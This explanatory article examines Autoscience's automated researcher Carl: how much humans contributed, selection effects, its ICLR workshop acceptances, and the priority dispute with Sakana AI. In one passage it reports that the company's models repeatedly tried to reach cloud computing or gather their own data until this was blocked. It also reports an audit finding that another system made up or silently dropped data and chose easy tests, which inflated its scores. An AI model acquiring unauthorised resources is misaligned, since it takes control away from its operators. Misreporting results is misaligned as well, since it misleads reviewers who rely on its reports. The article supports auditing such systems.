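# How Autoscience Institute describes its automated AI researcher Carl

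## What Autoscience says Carl does

Carl is an AI system for research in machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. Autoscience Institute, a Californian start-up, announced it in March 2025 as "an automated research scientist" that could take a project from hypothesis to finished paper. Carl runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), Autoscience co-founder Eliot Cowan says Carl differs from a chatbot in its purpose, which is to generate ideas, test them and produce findings. The announcement drew attention because workshops at a leading machine-learning conference had accepted three of Autoscience's four submissions.

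Built In SF's *Autoscience Institute*, a job-site profile in the company's own voice, gives 2024 as the company's founding year and lists six employees. Cowan, the chief executive, had worked on machine-learning projects at MIT and at X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative technology.

Cowan told the trade journalist Brian Buntz how Carl began (Buntz, 2025, *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first...*). He had several final projects due at once for machine learning seminars, found the work "quite systematic and repetitive", and wondered whether he could automate it. He wrote software to see how well an agent (a language model that can take actions such as running code) could think up ideas, read research, implement the ideas and write the paper. He said it did "a surprisingly good job" and sped up one project significantly, but he gave no measure of the quality or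 the time saved. From that one project he concluded that AI systems were very close to automating AI research, and the coursework tool grew into Carl.

### How a workshop reviews a paper

Computer scientists publish their most prestigious work at conferences rather than in journals. Carl's papers went to ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations. Besides the main conference, ICLR has workshops, which are smaller, less selective meetings on narrower themes, with their own organisers and reviewers. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) put the 2025 acceptance rate at 32% for the main conference and 70% for the workshop to which they had sent papers by The AI Scientist, a system from Autoscience's Tokyo competitor Sakana AI. Carl's papers went elsewhere, so the 70% is only a rough guide to how selective their reviewers were.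 The first of them was accepted to the Tiny Papers track, which takes short papers. Undark's remark that reviewers found Carl's papers "good enough for the conference" blurs the difference between the main conference and its workshops.

Review at these workshops is double-blind, so reviewers and authors do not know each other's identities. Each reviewer scores the paper, and the organisers then make the final decision in a meta-review, where they can reject a paper despite a good average score. One of Sakana AI's papers got scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept" and 7 means "accept". Sakana AI acknowledges in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* that the organisers could in theory still have rejected it. Autoscience says that Carl's papers did go through meta-review.

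### From the literature to a finished paper

Autoscience described Carl in a post titled *Meet Carl* and in a technical report. The description of Carl's three stages given here comes from AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (2025), which retold the company's account at length. The article keeps a good deal of promotional language (Carl is "a meticulous worker") and mentions no demonstration, so it is best read as a secondhand version of the company's description.

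In the first stage, Carl is supposed to read published papers in seconds, pick out possible directions and form hypotheses about AI that nobody has tested. A member of staff then signals "continue" or "stop" for a hypothesis. AI News does not explain how Carl finds the papers, who sets the topic, or how Carl chooses among its ideas. Yamada and colleagues give much more detail about The AI Scientist. A user names a subfield, and the system builds an archive of ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan. It then searches a database of scientific papers and discards any idea too close to existing work.

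In the second stage, Carl writes code to test the hypothesis, runs the code and turns the results into figures. Software can do this because machine learning experiments usually happen entirely on a computer.

In the third stage, Carl turns results and figures into a paper with a stated conclusion. Staff handled citations and formatting. AI News is not quite consistent on this point, since it lists accurate citation among Carl's abilities but later describes the Autoscience team checking the references by hand.

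Autoscience says Carl generated *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*, a paper the company publicised in April 2025; the abstract on the conference's website does not mention Carl. The paper examines how early in a chatbot's reply a refusal, such as declining a harmful request, becomes detectable. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each token its internal state is a long list of numbers, h. The experiment fits a logistic regression, about the simplest kind of classifier, to h at the first token of the reply. This classifier, which researchers call a probe, estimates the probability of a refusal as 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where the weights w and the constant b are fitted to examples whose outcome is already known.

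The probe predicted refusal with 93.1% accuracy on examples not used to fit it. Accurate prediction does not show that the model uses this information, so the experiment also altered the early internal states directly. According to the abstract, this could flip the model's decision between refusing and complying.

The design is sensible and modest, with a simple classifier fitted to the internals of a language model. The 93.1% figure is hard to judge from the abstract alone, which does not give the share of refusals in the test set. If nine prompts in ten led to a refusal, a program that always guessed "refusal" would score 90%. Buntz reports that the idea built on one of the first workshop submissions and that an "improved version of Carl" produced the longer paper, but does not say what the improvement was.

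### Technical details in the public accounts

The press coverage does not give enough detail to rebuild Carl. AI News reports that Carl occasionally used newer OpenAI models and "Deep Research" models, which search the web and write long reports. Staff copied the outputs across by hand because software could not yet call these models automatically. Neither AI News nor Buntz identifies the model that did most of the work or prints any of the prompts that steered it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), a study of flaws in AI research systems, lists Carl as not open-source.

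Autoscience's account also omits cost, although AI News credits Carl with "reducing experimental costs", and the number of projects started. The second omission matters because four submissions from five attempts would suggest a fairly dependable system, while four from five hundred would suggest one that occasionally produces something worth submitting and relies on people or software to select it. Some selection certainly took place, since AI News explains the "stop" signal as a way to avoid wasting computing resources, which only makes sense if some projects ended there. The same issue arises with Sakana AI's system, for which Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that they selected the most promising results by hand at each stage.

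Cowan came closest to giving a figure when he told Buntz that "sometimes we produce more papers than we can even read ourselves". R&D World, the magazine Buntz wrote for, printed the same sentence again in March 2026, probably repeating the original remark. If the remark is accurate, the submitted papers were a small part of the total output, at least by the time Cowan made it.

### Limits that Cowan described

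Cowan told Buntz that the company's models commonly try to connect to cloud computing, meaning rented machines reached over the internet, or to collect their own data. "They really love the idea," he said of gathering new data, but Autoscience had "completely blocked off" Carl's ability to do so for these experiments. He was describing a pattern of behaviour in which a system with a research task and some freedom to act tries to get more resources than its operators gave it. The block meant that the company, not Carl, decided what computing power and data the research could use. Cowan did not explain how the block worked or how often the attempts occurred.

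The other limit was planning ability. "Humans excel at long-horizon planning, which LLMs currently struggle with," Cowan said in April 2025. He thought the first step towards meaningful progress was to combine people's long-term strategy and recall with a model's capacity to process vast amounts of literature, and he expected AI to drive most research eventually. Although he was discussing the models of that time, this is a large concession from someone selling an automated scientist, because much of a senior scientist's job is deciding which research to pursue over the next year.

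He also told Undark that Autoscience had built standards into Carl, which is meant to avoid plagiarism and false attribution, make its results easier to reproduce, and stay away from human subjects and sensitive data. Undark does not report how Carl enforces these standards.

### How the claim changed in a year

In March 2025, Autoscience said that Carl "wrote multiple academic papers that passed peer review at workshops". An AI News article lists several tasks that people did, including helping to write the first paper.

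By late April the company could also cite the full-length paper on refusals, again at an ICLR workshop. It said humans had a smaller role in this paper, making only minor edits to citations and formatting. That account covers only changes to the text, and Buntz does not report whether staff still gave "continue" and "stop" signals during the work. In the same interview, Cowan called the earlier workshop papers "legitimate, end-to-end AI-generated research". Since Carl had help with the first paper, "end-to-end" must mean that it worked on every stage from hypothesis to manuscript, not that it worked alone.

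In March 2026 Autoscience announced that it had raised $14 million in a round led by the investment firm General Catalyst. In the release, the company credits its "autonomous lab" with the first peer-reviewed paper by an AI system, but doesn't name Carl or mention the edits or the checkpoints. SiliconANGLE's *Autoscience builds automated research lab for machine learning models with $14M* (2026) did repeat the line about minor edits. Autoscience also reports a new achievement in the release, a silver medal in Santa 2025, which was a contest on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to solve set problems in machine learning and data analysis. The company says that its system competed against 3,300 teams and that no "fully-autonomous system" had placed in a live, featured Kaggle competition before.

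R&D World reported this as the company's claim. Neither the release nor the magazine identifies the system that competed or explains what "fully-autonomous" covers, for example whether a person chose which solutions to enter. Cowan told R&D World that he finds it useful to have 100 systems work independently towards the same goal and then take the best result, but he did not say that the medal was won this way, or who or what chooses the best result.

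Even taken at face value, the medal is limited evidence about Carl. A Kaggle contest supplies the problem and the scoring method, while Carl is supposed to find its own question, decide what would count as an answer, and write up the result for other researchers. The medal is evidence of an ability to solve a problem that has already been defined, and only for whichever system Autoscience entered.

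### Mira, and autonomy as a goal

By then Autoscience also had a second product, called Mira. According to R&D World, Carl comes up with new hypotheses and writes papers about them, while Mira builds research ideas into the machine-learning models a customer already uses. Cowan reasoned that once a system can do research by itself, ideas are plentiful and implementing them is the hard part. The funding release similarly distinguishes "automated scientists", which invent and test algorithms, from "automated engineers", which put them to work, though it does not use the name Mira either. Semafor's *Autonomous labs seek to solve information overload* describes the commercial system as a set of agents that read public papers, connect to a company's machine-learning tools and run experiments to improve its models. The release lists finance, manufacturing and fraud detection as the first uses.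 Success for Mira in those areas would count in the company's favour, but it would not show how much of the ICLR papers was Carl's own work.

In April 2025, seven weeks after Carl's announcement, Autoscience's Cowan described full autonomy as something still to come. "We're focused on achieving full autonomy, without human intervention," he told Buntz, adding that "once we can do that", the company could run hundreds of thousands of automated researchers building on each other's work. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues, citing Autoscience's own document, marked all three of Carl's stages as semi-automated.

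Autoscience reports full autonomy as a result only for the Kaggle medal. For Carl's papers, it remained an aim. By March 2026, the company also aimed to have the system improve its own training, which Cowan told R&D World was "certainly on our roadmap".

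## What people did in Carl's research

In March 2025 Autoscience was fairly open about the help Carl had. Its account, as retold by AI News, lists several jobs that staff still did. Most of these jobs sound clerical, and some were, but others affected what reviewers read or which papers reached them.

### Help with the manuscripts

The simplest job was copying outputs into Carl from models that its software could not yet call. Autoscience expected this to end once the software could call them. If staff pasted the text unchanged, a machine still wrote it, and it would be pedantic to count the copying against the claim that AI generated the research. But AI News does not mention who wrote the prompts for those models, and a model's output depends a good deal on its prompt.

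Staff also corrected references and formatted the papers for the venue. Formatting is cosmetic, but correcting references can affect a paper's content, because language models sometimes credit the wrong people or cite papers that do not exist. Sakana AI found that its own system had credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network, to a 2016 source by Goodfellow instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who described it in 1997. That kind of error is quick to fix. But if a claim rests on a paper that does not exist, whoever fixes the reference has to find real support for the claim or cut it, which is closer to writing. AI News does not report how many references staff changed in Carl's papers.

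For the first paper, staff also helped with the related-work section and refined the language. That section describes earlier research and explains how the new paper differs from it. Reviewers use it to judge originality, so helping with it means helping with the paper's argument. Yamada and colleagues describe software that can attempt this step, The AI Scientist, which searches a database of papers over 20 rounds and writes a justification for each citation it adds. Autoscience says that updates to Carl made the extra help unnecessary for later submissions.

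It is unclear how much human help the first paper got. AI News reports that staff "helped craft" the related-work section, while Sakana AI, a competitor, says people wrote it. Sakana AI quotes fragments of Autoscience's technical report, but the verb "write" is outside the quotation marks and so is Sakana AI's own. Undark reports only "varying levels of human input" across the papers.

The table below lists what people did for each paper, according to Autoscience. "In general" means that in March 2025 the company described the task as part of Carl's process without linking it to a particular paper.

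| Task | First paper | Later short papers | Full-length paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue-or-stop signals | In general | In general | Not reported |
| Correcting citations and formatting | Yes | Yes | Yes, "minor" edits |
| Copying outputs by hand | In general, "occasionally" | In general, "occasionally" | Not reported |
| Related-work section | Yes | No, says the company | No, by implication |
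| Refining the language | Yes | No, says the company | No, by implication |
| Checks of code, results and novelty | In general | In general | Not reported |
| Choosing the research area | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Choosing which finished papers to submit | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The "by implication" entries are based on the company's statement to Buntz that human edits to the full-length paper were limited to citations and formatting. Buntz does not report whether a person or the software decided to expand an idea from the earlier submissions into this paper.

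### The checkpoints

Luo and colleagues describe Carl together with a similar system called Zochi. They write that human experts must verify the output at three points before the work goes further: after the idea, after the experiments, and after the write-up. That sounds more demanding than the bare "continue" or "stop" in AI News.

The company says the signals are there to save computing resources. That makes good sense at the first checkpoint, where stopping a poor idea avoids all the computing needed to test it. It makes less sense at the second, because the experiments have already run, and it cannot explain a checkpoint after the paper is written. By then the main thing left to decide is whether the paper is good enough to send out, so a "stop" signal there is a judgement of the paper's quality.

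The company also maintains, in AI News's paraphrase, that the signals do "not influence the specifics of the research itself". For a single project this is plausible. A "continue" contains no advice about which data to use or how to read a graph, and a project that gets one at every checkpoint has the same content it would have had with nobody watching. (The claim would fail if staff restarted stopped projects with new instructions, but there is no report that they did.)

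The claim is wrong for Carl's submitted papers as a group, because people decided which specifics survived. If Carl proposed ten ideas about image recognition and ten about refusals, and staff continued only the second ten, Carl's papers would all be about refusals even though nobody had told it to study them. Staff may also influence Carl's topics more slowly, through the company's corpus, the body of text its systems draw on. Cowan told Buntz that the company was feeding the results of its internal studies back into that corpus. If stopped projects leave no results behind, staff decisions about which projects to continue also shape what Carl reads and therefore what it proposes next.

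An invented example shows how large the effect of selection can be. Suppose Carl has 20 projects under way, 2 good and 18 weak. Four projects picked at random would include 0.4 good ones on average (4 × 2/20), with about a 37% chance of at least one. Now suppose people first stop 15 of the weak projects. Four picked at random from the remaining five would include 1.6 good ones on average (4 × 2/5), and at least one is certain because only 3 weak ones remain. The expected share of good papers among the submissions rises from 10% to 40% without anyone editing the papers.

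The gain comes from people's judgement, since stopping 15 of the 20 projects at random would leave the average at 0.4. That judgement doesn't have to be very accurate. If people also stopped one of the two good projects by mistake, the four remaining projects would include one good one, still 2.5 times the unfiltered average. How closely this matches Carl's case depends on how many projects staff stopped and how well they could spot the weak ones, and AI News reports neither. Cowan accepts the general principle. He told R&D World that keeping the best of 100 parallel runs leads to "meaningfully better outcomes" than a single attempt, although he was talking about the company's newer work.

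Selection can also make results look better than they are, because staff who see the scores before deciding which projects to continue will tend to keep those that got lucky. Luo and colleagues demonstrated a version of this in software. Machine learning researchers develop a method on training and validation data and should keep a separate test set for one final measurement. Luo's team tested The AI Scientist-v2, the version of Sakana AI's system behind its workshop papers. They gave its selection step sets of five candidate experiments ranked by their training and validation scores. When the test scores agreed with the ranking, the system never chose the bottom candidate in 200 trials. When the team reversed the test scores, so that this candidate had the best one, the system chose it 49% of the time. Staff at Carl's second checkpoint could make the same mistake if they saw test scores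 there.

### The company's own checks

AI News reports that before submitting anything, Autoscience staff reviewed every line of Carl's code, reran the experiments, checked whether the ideas were new, and looked for plagiarism and bad citations. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and Berkeley also examined the work at a hackathon.

Reading the code is probably the most useful of these, because the code determines what happened in an experiment and the paper only describes it. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in their technical report on Sakana AI's The AI Scientist-v2, describe going through the code behind their one paper that scored above the workshop's bar. They found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, so the system had partly tested its method on examples already used in training. The workshop reviewers raised several weaknesses, but the report's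 summary of them does not include the overlap.

Luo and colleagues tested how much access to the code helps by asking a language model to judge whether research projects had leaked test data into training. Half of the projects had. With only the paper, the model was right 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance. With the code and the logs of the research process, it was right 80% of the time. Autoscience's staff had the code, so they were in a better position than someone with only the paper.

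Rerunning an experiment catches numbers that the code does not produce. It also catches lucky results if the reruns start from different random values. It would not catch Sakana AI's overlapping data, because the overlap would be there in every run. AI News says the reruns ensured that Carl's findings were not "coincidental anomalies", but it does not say how often staff ran each experiment or what they varied.

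A novelty search can find an earlier paper with the same idea if the searcher thinks of the terms used in it, but it cannot establish that no such paper exists. Plagiarism software mostly compares wording, so it is poor at detecting an old idea in new words. Luo and colleagues cite work by Gupta and Pruthi in which AI systems plagiarised in ways that got past traditional detectors. Checking originality therefore depends mostly on the novelty search, which AI News calls "extensive" without giving further detail.

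The hackathon is the only check on the list that involved outsiders, who might notice errors that the company's staff had missed or had reasons to overlook. AI News reports that the participants "independently verified" the research. It doesn't name them or say who chose them, how long they had, or whether they saw the code, so "verified" could have meant an afternoon of reading or a week of replication.

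Neither AI News nor Buntz reports what these checks found, or even how many errors there were. It would be surprising if a line-by-line reading of machine-written code from several projects had found none. Sakana AI, by contrast, published its staff's reviews of all three of its submissions alongside the papers, including the faults they found. It is also unclear what Autoscience did when a check failed. Dropping the paper would make the check another round of selection, while repairing the code would mean that staff took part in the research.

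These checks applied to submissions, not to the surplus of papers that the company's staff cannot read. Cowan told Buntz that there might soon be "research based on prior research that no human has ever read". An error in an unread paper could carry over into a later one that staff do check, and someone reading the later paper's code might have no reason to suspect it.

### How Sakana AI's staff chose their papers

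Sakana AI says that people selected among The AI Scientist-v2's ideas and manuscripts but did not edit its code, results, figures or text. Yamada and colleagues write in the 2025 report that the system produced around twenty ideas on the workshop's theme, then roughly twenty more after the team changed the instructions to ask for practical applications. People chose three of these forty or so ideas. The system ran each of the three several times from different random starting points, and people picked the best manuscript for each idea, judging by coherence and scientific quality.

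The 2026 paper by Yamada and colleagues gives larger numbers, with 25 ideas in core machine learning and 136 in applied topics. It does not explain how roughly twenty applied ideas became 136. The paper that scored above the workshop's bar was one of 24 write-ups of the same idea, produced after 8 experimental attempts. The other two papers came from sets of 7 and 6 write-ups. People also picked real-world datasets for the applied work, including one on detecting pests, and then kept an idea that suited the pest dataset. Sakana AI said in March 2025 that its staff "merely" supplied a broad topic and picked three papers, which understates their part. In the same announcement, it said staff "encouraged" the system to repeat its experiments several times. That could be a standing instruction in the software or a request made for these papers, and a specific request would weaken a claim of no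 intervention.

Sakana AI's staff selected drafts partly for tidiness. They discarded attempts whose code crashed or did not test the hypothesis, then checked the drafts for citation placeholders, missing figures and excess pages. Autoscience's staff repaired such faults by hand, whereas Sakana AI's staff could discard a faulty draft and take another, with a decent chance of finding a clean one among 24. No human edited the resulting paper, but people did a good deal of reading to select it.

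Yamada and colleagues reply that the chosen papers would have existed anyway, along with many worse ones and at a higher total cost. In the 2025 report they compare themselves to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. This seems right as an argument about authorship, since a professor who picks the best of 24 drafts has not written it. But the best draft is a poor measure of the students' usual standard. The team concedes this, saying it wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives review, and left how often it could do so for later.

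### What "autonomous" can cover

Editing matters most to the question of who made a particular paper. By that measure, Carl's first paper was not autonomous, because people helped write it. The later papers come much closer if Autoscience's account is accurate, though the reservation about citations still applies.

A paper that Carl wrote without help is still Carl's work after people have selected it from a larger set. But the acceptance rate depends on both Carl's work and those people's judgement, so calling Carl autonomous because of that rate gives it credit for their judgement.

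Someone who verifies the code, finds it sound and changes nothing has not contributed to the paper, which can still count as autonomous work. But Carl has not shown that it can distinguish a sound result from a broken one by itself, and a company planning for hundreds of thousands of automated researchers would need its systems to do this.

Other developers have described their systems more modestly. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system of the same name that automated parts of a project on training neural networks. People thoroughly verified the work and edited the manuscript, which the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted for a main conference talk. The developers present the paper as the work of human researchers who used the system as a tool, and they hold the human authors responsible for the paper's claims. If the hypothesis and experiments in Carl's first paper were Carl's, as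 Autoscience says, that description would understate Carl's role in the paper as a whole, but it fits the related-work section better than "autonomous" does.

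## What peer review and outside checks established

### The acceptances and the withdrawal

By early March 2025 Autoscience had submitted four of Carl's papers to ICLR workshops, which accepted three. The company then withdrew them because, according to AI News, organisers might need time to write rules for papers by autonomous systems and Autoscience wanted to avoid controversy in the meantime. The company argued that sound results should count whether a human or an AI produced them, but that readers should be able to tell AI-generated work from human work.

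Workshops almost certainly accepted papers by Carl. Sakana AI had good reason to challenge the acceptances but concedes them, and it links to the reviews that Autoscience published for two of the papers. The exact number accepted is less certain, because Buntz and Undark both report three out of four but neither quotes an organiser.

The acceptance of the full-length paper, *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*, became public seven weeks later. The paper is almost certainly not one of the original three, though nobody says so outright. Buntz presents it as a further success after those acceptances, and the earlier idea it built on could even have come from the rejected paper. Carl's acceptance record cannot be updated to four out of five, because Buntz does not say how many full-length papers Autoscience submitted.

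ICLR's website lists this paper, so Autoscience apparently did not withdraw it. Buntz does not explain what had changed since March, when the company thought it wiser to wait for rules. The abstract does not mention Carl, which fits poorly with the company's view that readers should be able to tell when AI produced the work. A disclosure elsewhere in the paper would meet that standard.

### What the full-length paper shows

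The probe's 93.1% accuracy suggests that a signal of refusal is present by the first token of the reply. This falls short of the abstract's stated aim of pinpointing when such signals emerge, because the signal may have appeared earlier, while the model was still processing the user's request. To find out, researchers would have to fit classifiers at earlier positions too and see where accuracy falls to chance.

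The experiment that flipped the model's decisions is stronger evidence, but it needs a control. Such experiments commonly add a multiple of some direction v to the internal state h, so that the model continues from h + αv. If α is large enough, almost any direction will disrupt the model, which may then stop refusing because it no longer makes sense. The natural control is a random direction of the same length. The abstract mentions neither such a control nor how many decisions flipped.

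Another team could easily check all this, since logistic regression needs very little computing power. Buntz mentions no independent replication, and Undark doesn't discuss the paper. Acceptance is no substitute for replication, because human reviewers often lack the time to reproduce results, as Cowan himself told Buntz.

A successful replication would confirm the finding, but not whether Carl or a person had the idea, wrote the code or drafted the text. ICLR's page confirms the paper's title and abstract, and Autoscience's account is the only source for the rest.

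### The dispute over who was first

Autoscience announced Carl's acceptances on 3 March 2025. Less than two weeks later, Buntz (2025) reported a rival claim from Tokyo-based Sakana AI in *Sakana AI claims first fully AI-generated paper passes peer review*. On 17 March, R&D World added an editor's note saying that Autoscience had claimed a similar milestone earlier and that the magazine was investigating both claims. In April, Buntz presented Autoscience's arguments but did not settle the matter. In March 2026, R&D World still used the phrase "what the company calls the first", and Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* also attributes the earlier date to Autoscience.

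Autoscience was first by date. Sakana AI replies that Carl's papers were only partly AI-generated because people wrote or edited some of the text, whereas nobody edited Sakana AI's own. It also says that Carl's papers were accepted too easily. According to Sakana AI, Autoscience's technical report shows that reviewers on average recommended rejection, but the Tiny Papers track accepted the papers anyway because it aims to be inclusive.

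According to Buntz, Autoscience argues that Carl had the higher acceptance rate, that its papers went through meta-review, and that they went to standard workshops rather than a niche one about negative results.

Meta-review is weaker evidence of the quality of Carl's papers than it sounds. If Sakana AI has read the technical report correctly, the reviewers leaned towards rejection and the organisers accepted the papers at meta-review anyway.

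Sakana AI's paper, by contrast, has good scores but no final decision. It received 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33. Sakana AI calls these scores "clearly above the threshold", while Buntz puts the threshold at 6 and the paper "just above" it. The ranking supports Sakana AI's description, because the paper placed in about the top 45% of 43 submissions, or roughly 19th, and a workshop that accepts 70% would take about 30.

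The organisers held no meta-review because Sakana AI had agreed beforehand to withdraw any successful paper. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* says the organisers confirmed that they would probably have accepted Sakana AI's paper. The institute has ties to the project, so its account is not neutral, but it fits the review scores. Sakana AI acknowledges that the organisers could have rejected the paper, but elsewhere describes it as accepted.

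High scores did not mean a clean paper, either. The reviewers complained of imprecise definitions and of claims that contradicted the data, Buntz reports.

Whether Autoscience or Sakana AI was first depends on the criterion. Autoscience was the first of the two to announce that workshops had accepted papers produced largely by an AI system. Sakana AI has the better claim to the first paper that scored above the acceptance threshold without any human editing. Neither company had a paper that was both formally accepted and unedited by humans, though Carl's full-length paper comes close if the edits were as minor as Autoscience says.

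Other developers soon aimed higher than workshops. Scientific American reports that the company Intology claims its system Zochi got a paper through peer review for the main proceedings of a leading language-processing conference. People verified the results before submission and dealt with the reviewers.

### How demanding the venues were

By 2025, ICLR had closed its general venue for tiny papers and asked each workshop to run its own track for them, but AI News and Sakana AI both write as if there were a single Tiny Papers track. Acceptance standards could therefore vary between workshops, and neither AI News nor Buntz names the workshops that accepted Carl's papers.

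The aims listed on one workshop's page, *Tiny Papers Track*, include giving beginners an approachable way into the ICLR community and celebrating "intermediate breakthroughs". Nothing indicates that Carl's papers went to this workshop, but if their track had similar aims, Sakana AI is right that the requirements were lower. Autoscience could still truthfully say that it used standard workshops, since the easier track was part of an ordinary workshop.

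Sakana AI's venue, the workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was also unusual in encouraging papers about methods that failed. The AI Scientist-v2's paper reported no significant improvement from a change to neural network training that was meant to help networks combine familiar parts in new ways. Sakana AI says it chose the workshop for its broad scope, since most others focus on one narrow topic, and argues that science suffers when there is nowhere to publish negative results.

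That is a good defence of the workshop but a weaker one of the test, because a system that can publish its failures doesn't need to find anything that works. A negative result is also informative only if the experiment was sound, because a bug can make a good method look useless. In this case, Sakana AI's own staff found that the training and test data overlapped.

### Three out of four against one out of three

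Autoscience's comparison of acceptance rates, 75% for Carl and 33% for Sakana AI's system, covers only seven papers. Three of Carl's four were accepted, and one of Sakana AI's three. If the two systems were equally good and the venues equally strict, all 35 ways of choosing the four accepted papers from the seven would be equally likely. Exactly three of the accepted papers would be Carl's in 12 of those (4 ways to choose Carl's three, times 3 ways to choose Sakana AI's one), and all four would be Carl's in one. The chance of a result at least this favourable to Carl would therefore be 13/35, or about 37%.

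Luck alone would produce a result like this more than a third of the time, so the result doesn't show which system is better. More papers would not be enough to make the comparison reliable, because the venues differed and people at both companies influenced which papers reached them.

Comparing each system with ordinary submissions is more useful. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who was not involved in Sakana AI's study, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%. At that rate, at least one of three papers would be accepted 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³).

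The acceptance rate at Carl's workshops is unknown. If it was also 70%, four ordinary papers would match or beat Carl's three acceptances about 65% of the time (4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴). On an inclusive track with a higher rate, they would do so more often. Carl's record is consistent with papers of about average quality for a workshop, which would be a real achievement for software in early 2025, but it is not evidence that they were better than average.

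### What the reviewers knew

Sakana AI ran its submission as an experiment, with the consent of ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers and the approval of a university ethics board. Its reviewers knew that three of the 43 papers might be AI-generated, but not which three. According to Undark, Carl's reviewers did not know that one of the "authors" was an AI system.

Carl's was the cleaner test in one respect, because its reviewers judged the papers as they would any others. Reviewers who have been warned that some papers may be AI-generated may look for machine-made mistakes, or mark down a dull human paper because they suspect AI wrote it. But Carl's reviewers never agreed to take part in an experiment, and neither AI News nor Undark reports whether Autoscience told the organisers in advance.

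Conferences have since tightened their rules. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers and that authors must state how they used AI. The rule relies on authors being honest, because Sui acknowledged that journals and conferences usually have no reliable way to detect AI-generated contributions. Detection software would not have helped much with Carl, since Autoscience openly credits Carl with the papers and the uncertainty is about how much people contributed.

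### Auditing the logs and the code

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who co-wrote *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, told Undark that journals and conferences should check such claims by auditing the code an AI system generates and the log of its research process, as well as the paper.

Luo's team showed why with an invented task that no language model could have memorised. A program must decide whether a sequence of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. The team then secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data at random. Since nobody can predict a random flip, even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%.

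In four of twenty runs, The AI Scientist-v2 reported scores of 97% to 100%. The team found that it had often used only part of the supplied data or made up new data, and that its papers sometimes failed to mention this. The team did not find it training on the test data, but its choice of tests was skewed. When it could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18% when it could not.

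In 82% of the runs where the other system they tested, Agent Laboratory, chose datasets, it took the first four on the list, regardless of what they were.

Luo and colleagues did not test Carl, and it may not have these faults. Both systems they examined are open-source, so outsiders could run them hundreds of times. Outsiders can't do that with Carl unless Autoscience gives them access.

The team's audit test covered leaked test data and three other kinds of fault. Across all four, the language model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. This doesn't directly measure what a human reviewer would miss, but a human reviewer also can't see a swapped dataset in a paper that doesn't mention it.

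People would still need to follow up on an audit like this. With full access, the model caught 78% of the faulty projects but also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 10 projects in 100 were faulty, it would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag 27 others. The researchers planted some of the faults by hand, and real ones may be harder to spot. The audit also depends on logs that the developer supplies and could trim.

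Shah's proposal is about bad methods, but Carl's logs would be just as useful for showing who did what. A complete log would show how many ideas Carl started with, which ones staff stopped, and what they changed in the text. Readers would learn far more about Carl's autonomy from that than from a fifth or sixth workshop acceptance.

### Which claims have outside support

| Claim | Status | Basis |
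|---|---|---|
| ICLR lists the full-length paper on refusals | Confirmed by an outside record | The conference's page gives the title and abstract |
| The paper reports 93.1% accuracy and flipped decisions | Confirmed as what the paper reports | The abstract; no replication in the coverage |
| A Tiny Papers track accepted short papers by Carl | Confirmed by a competitor | Sakana AI concedes it and links to reviews of two papers |
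| Workshops accepted exactly three of four | Supported only by the company | Buntz and Undark give the figure without quoting an organiser |
| Carl produced the full-length paper with only minor human edits | Supported only by the company | Autoscience's statement to Buntz |
| Staff and outside researchers verified the work before submission | Supported only by the company | Autoscience's account in AI News |
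| Carl was the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research | Disputed | Autoscience announced first; Sakana AI says only its own paper was fully AI-generated |
| Carl's short papers met the usual standard of an ICLR workshop | Disputed | Autoscience cites meta-review; Sakana AI cites poor scores and an easier track |
| Carl's acceptance rate sets it above Sakana AI's system | Disputed | Seven papers at different venues; luck alone gives such a split about 37% of the time |
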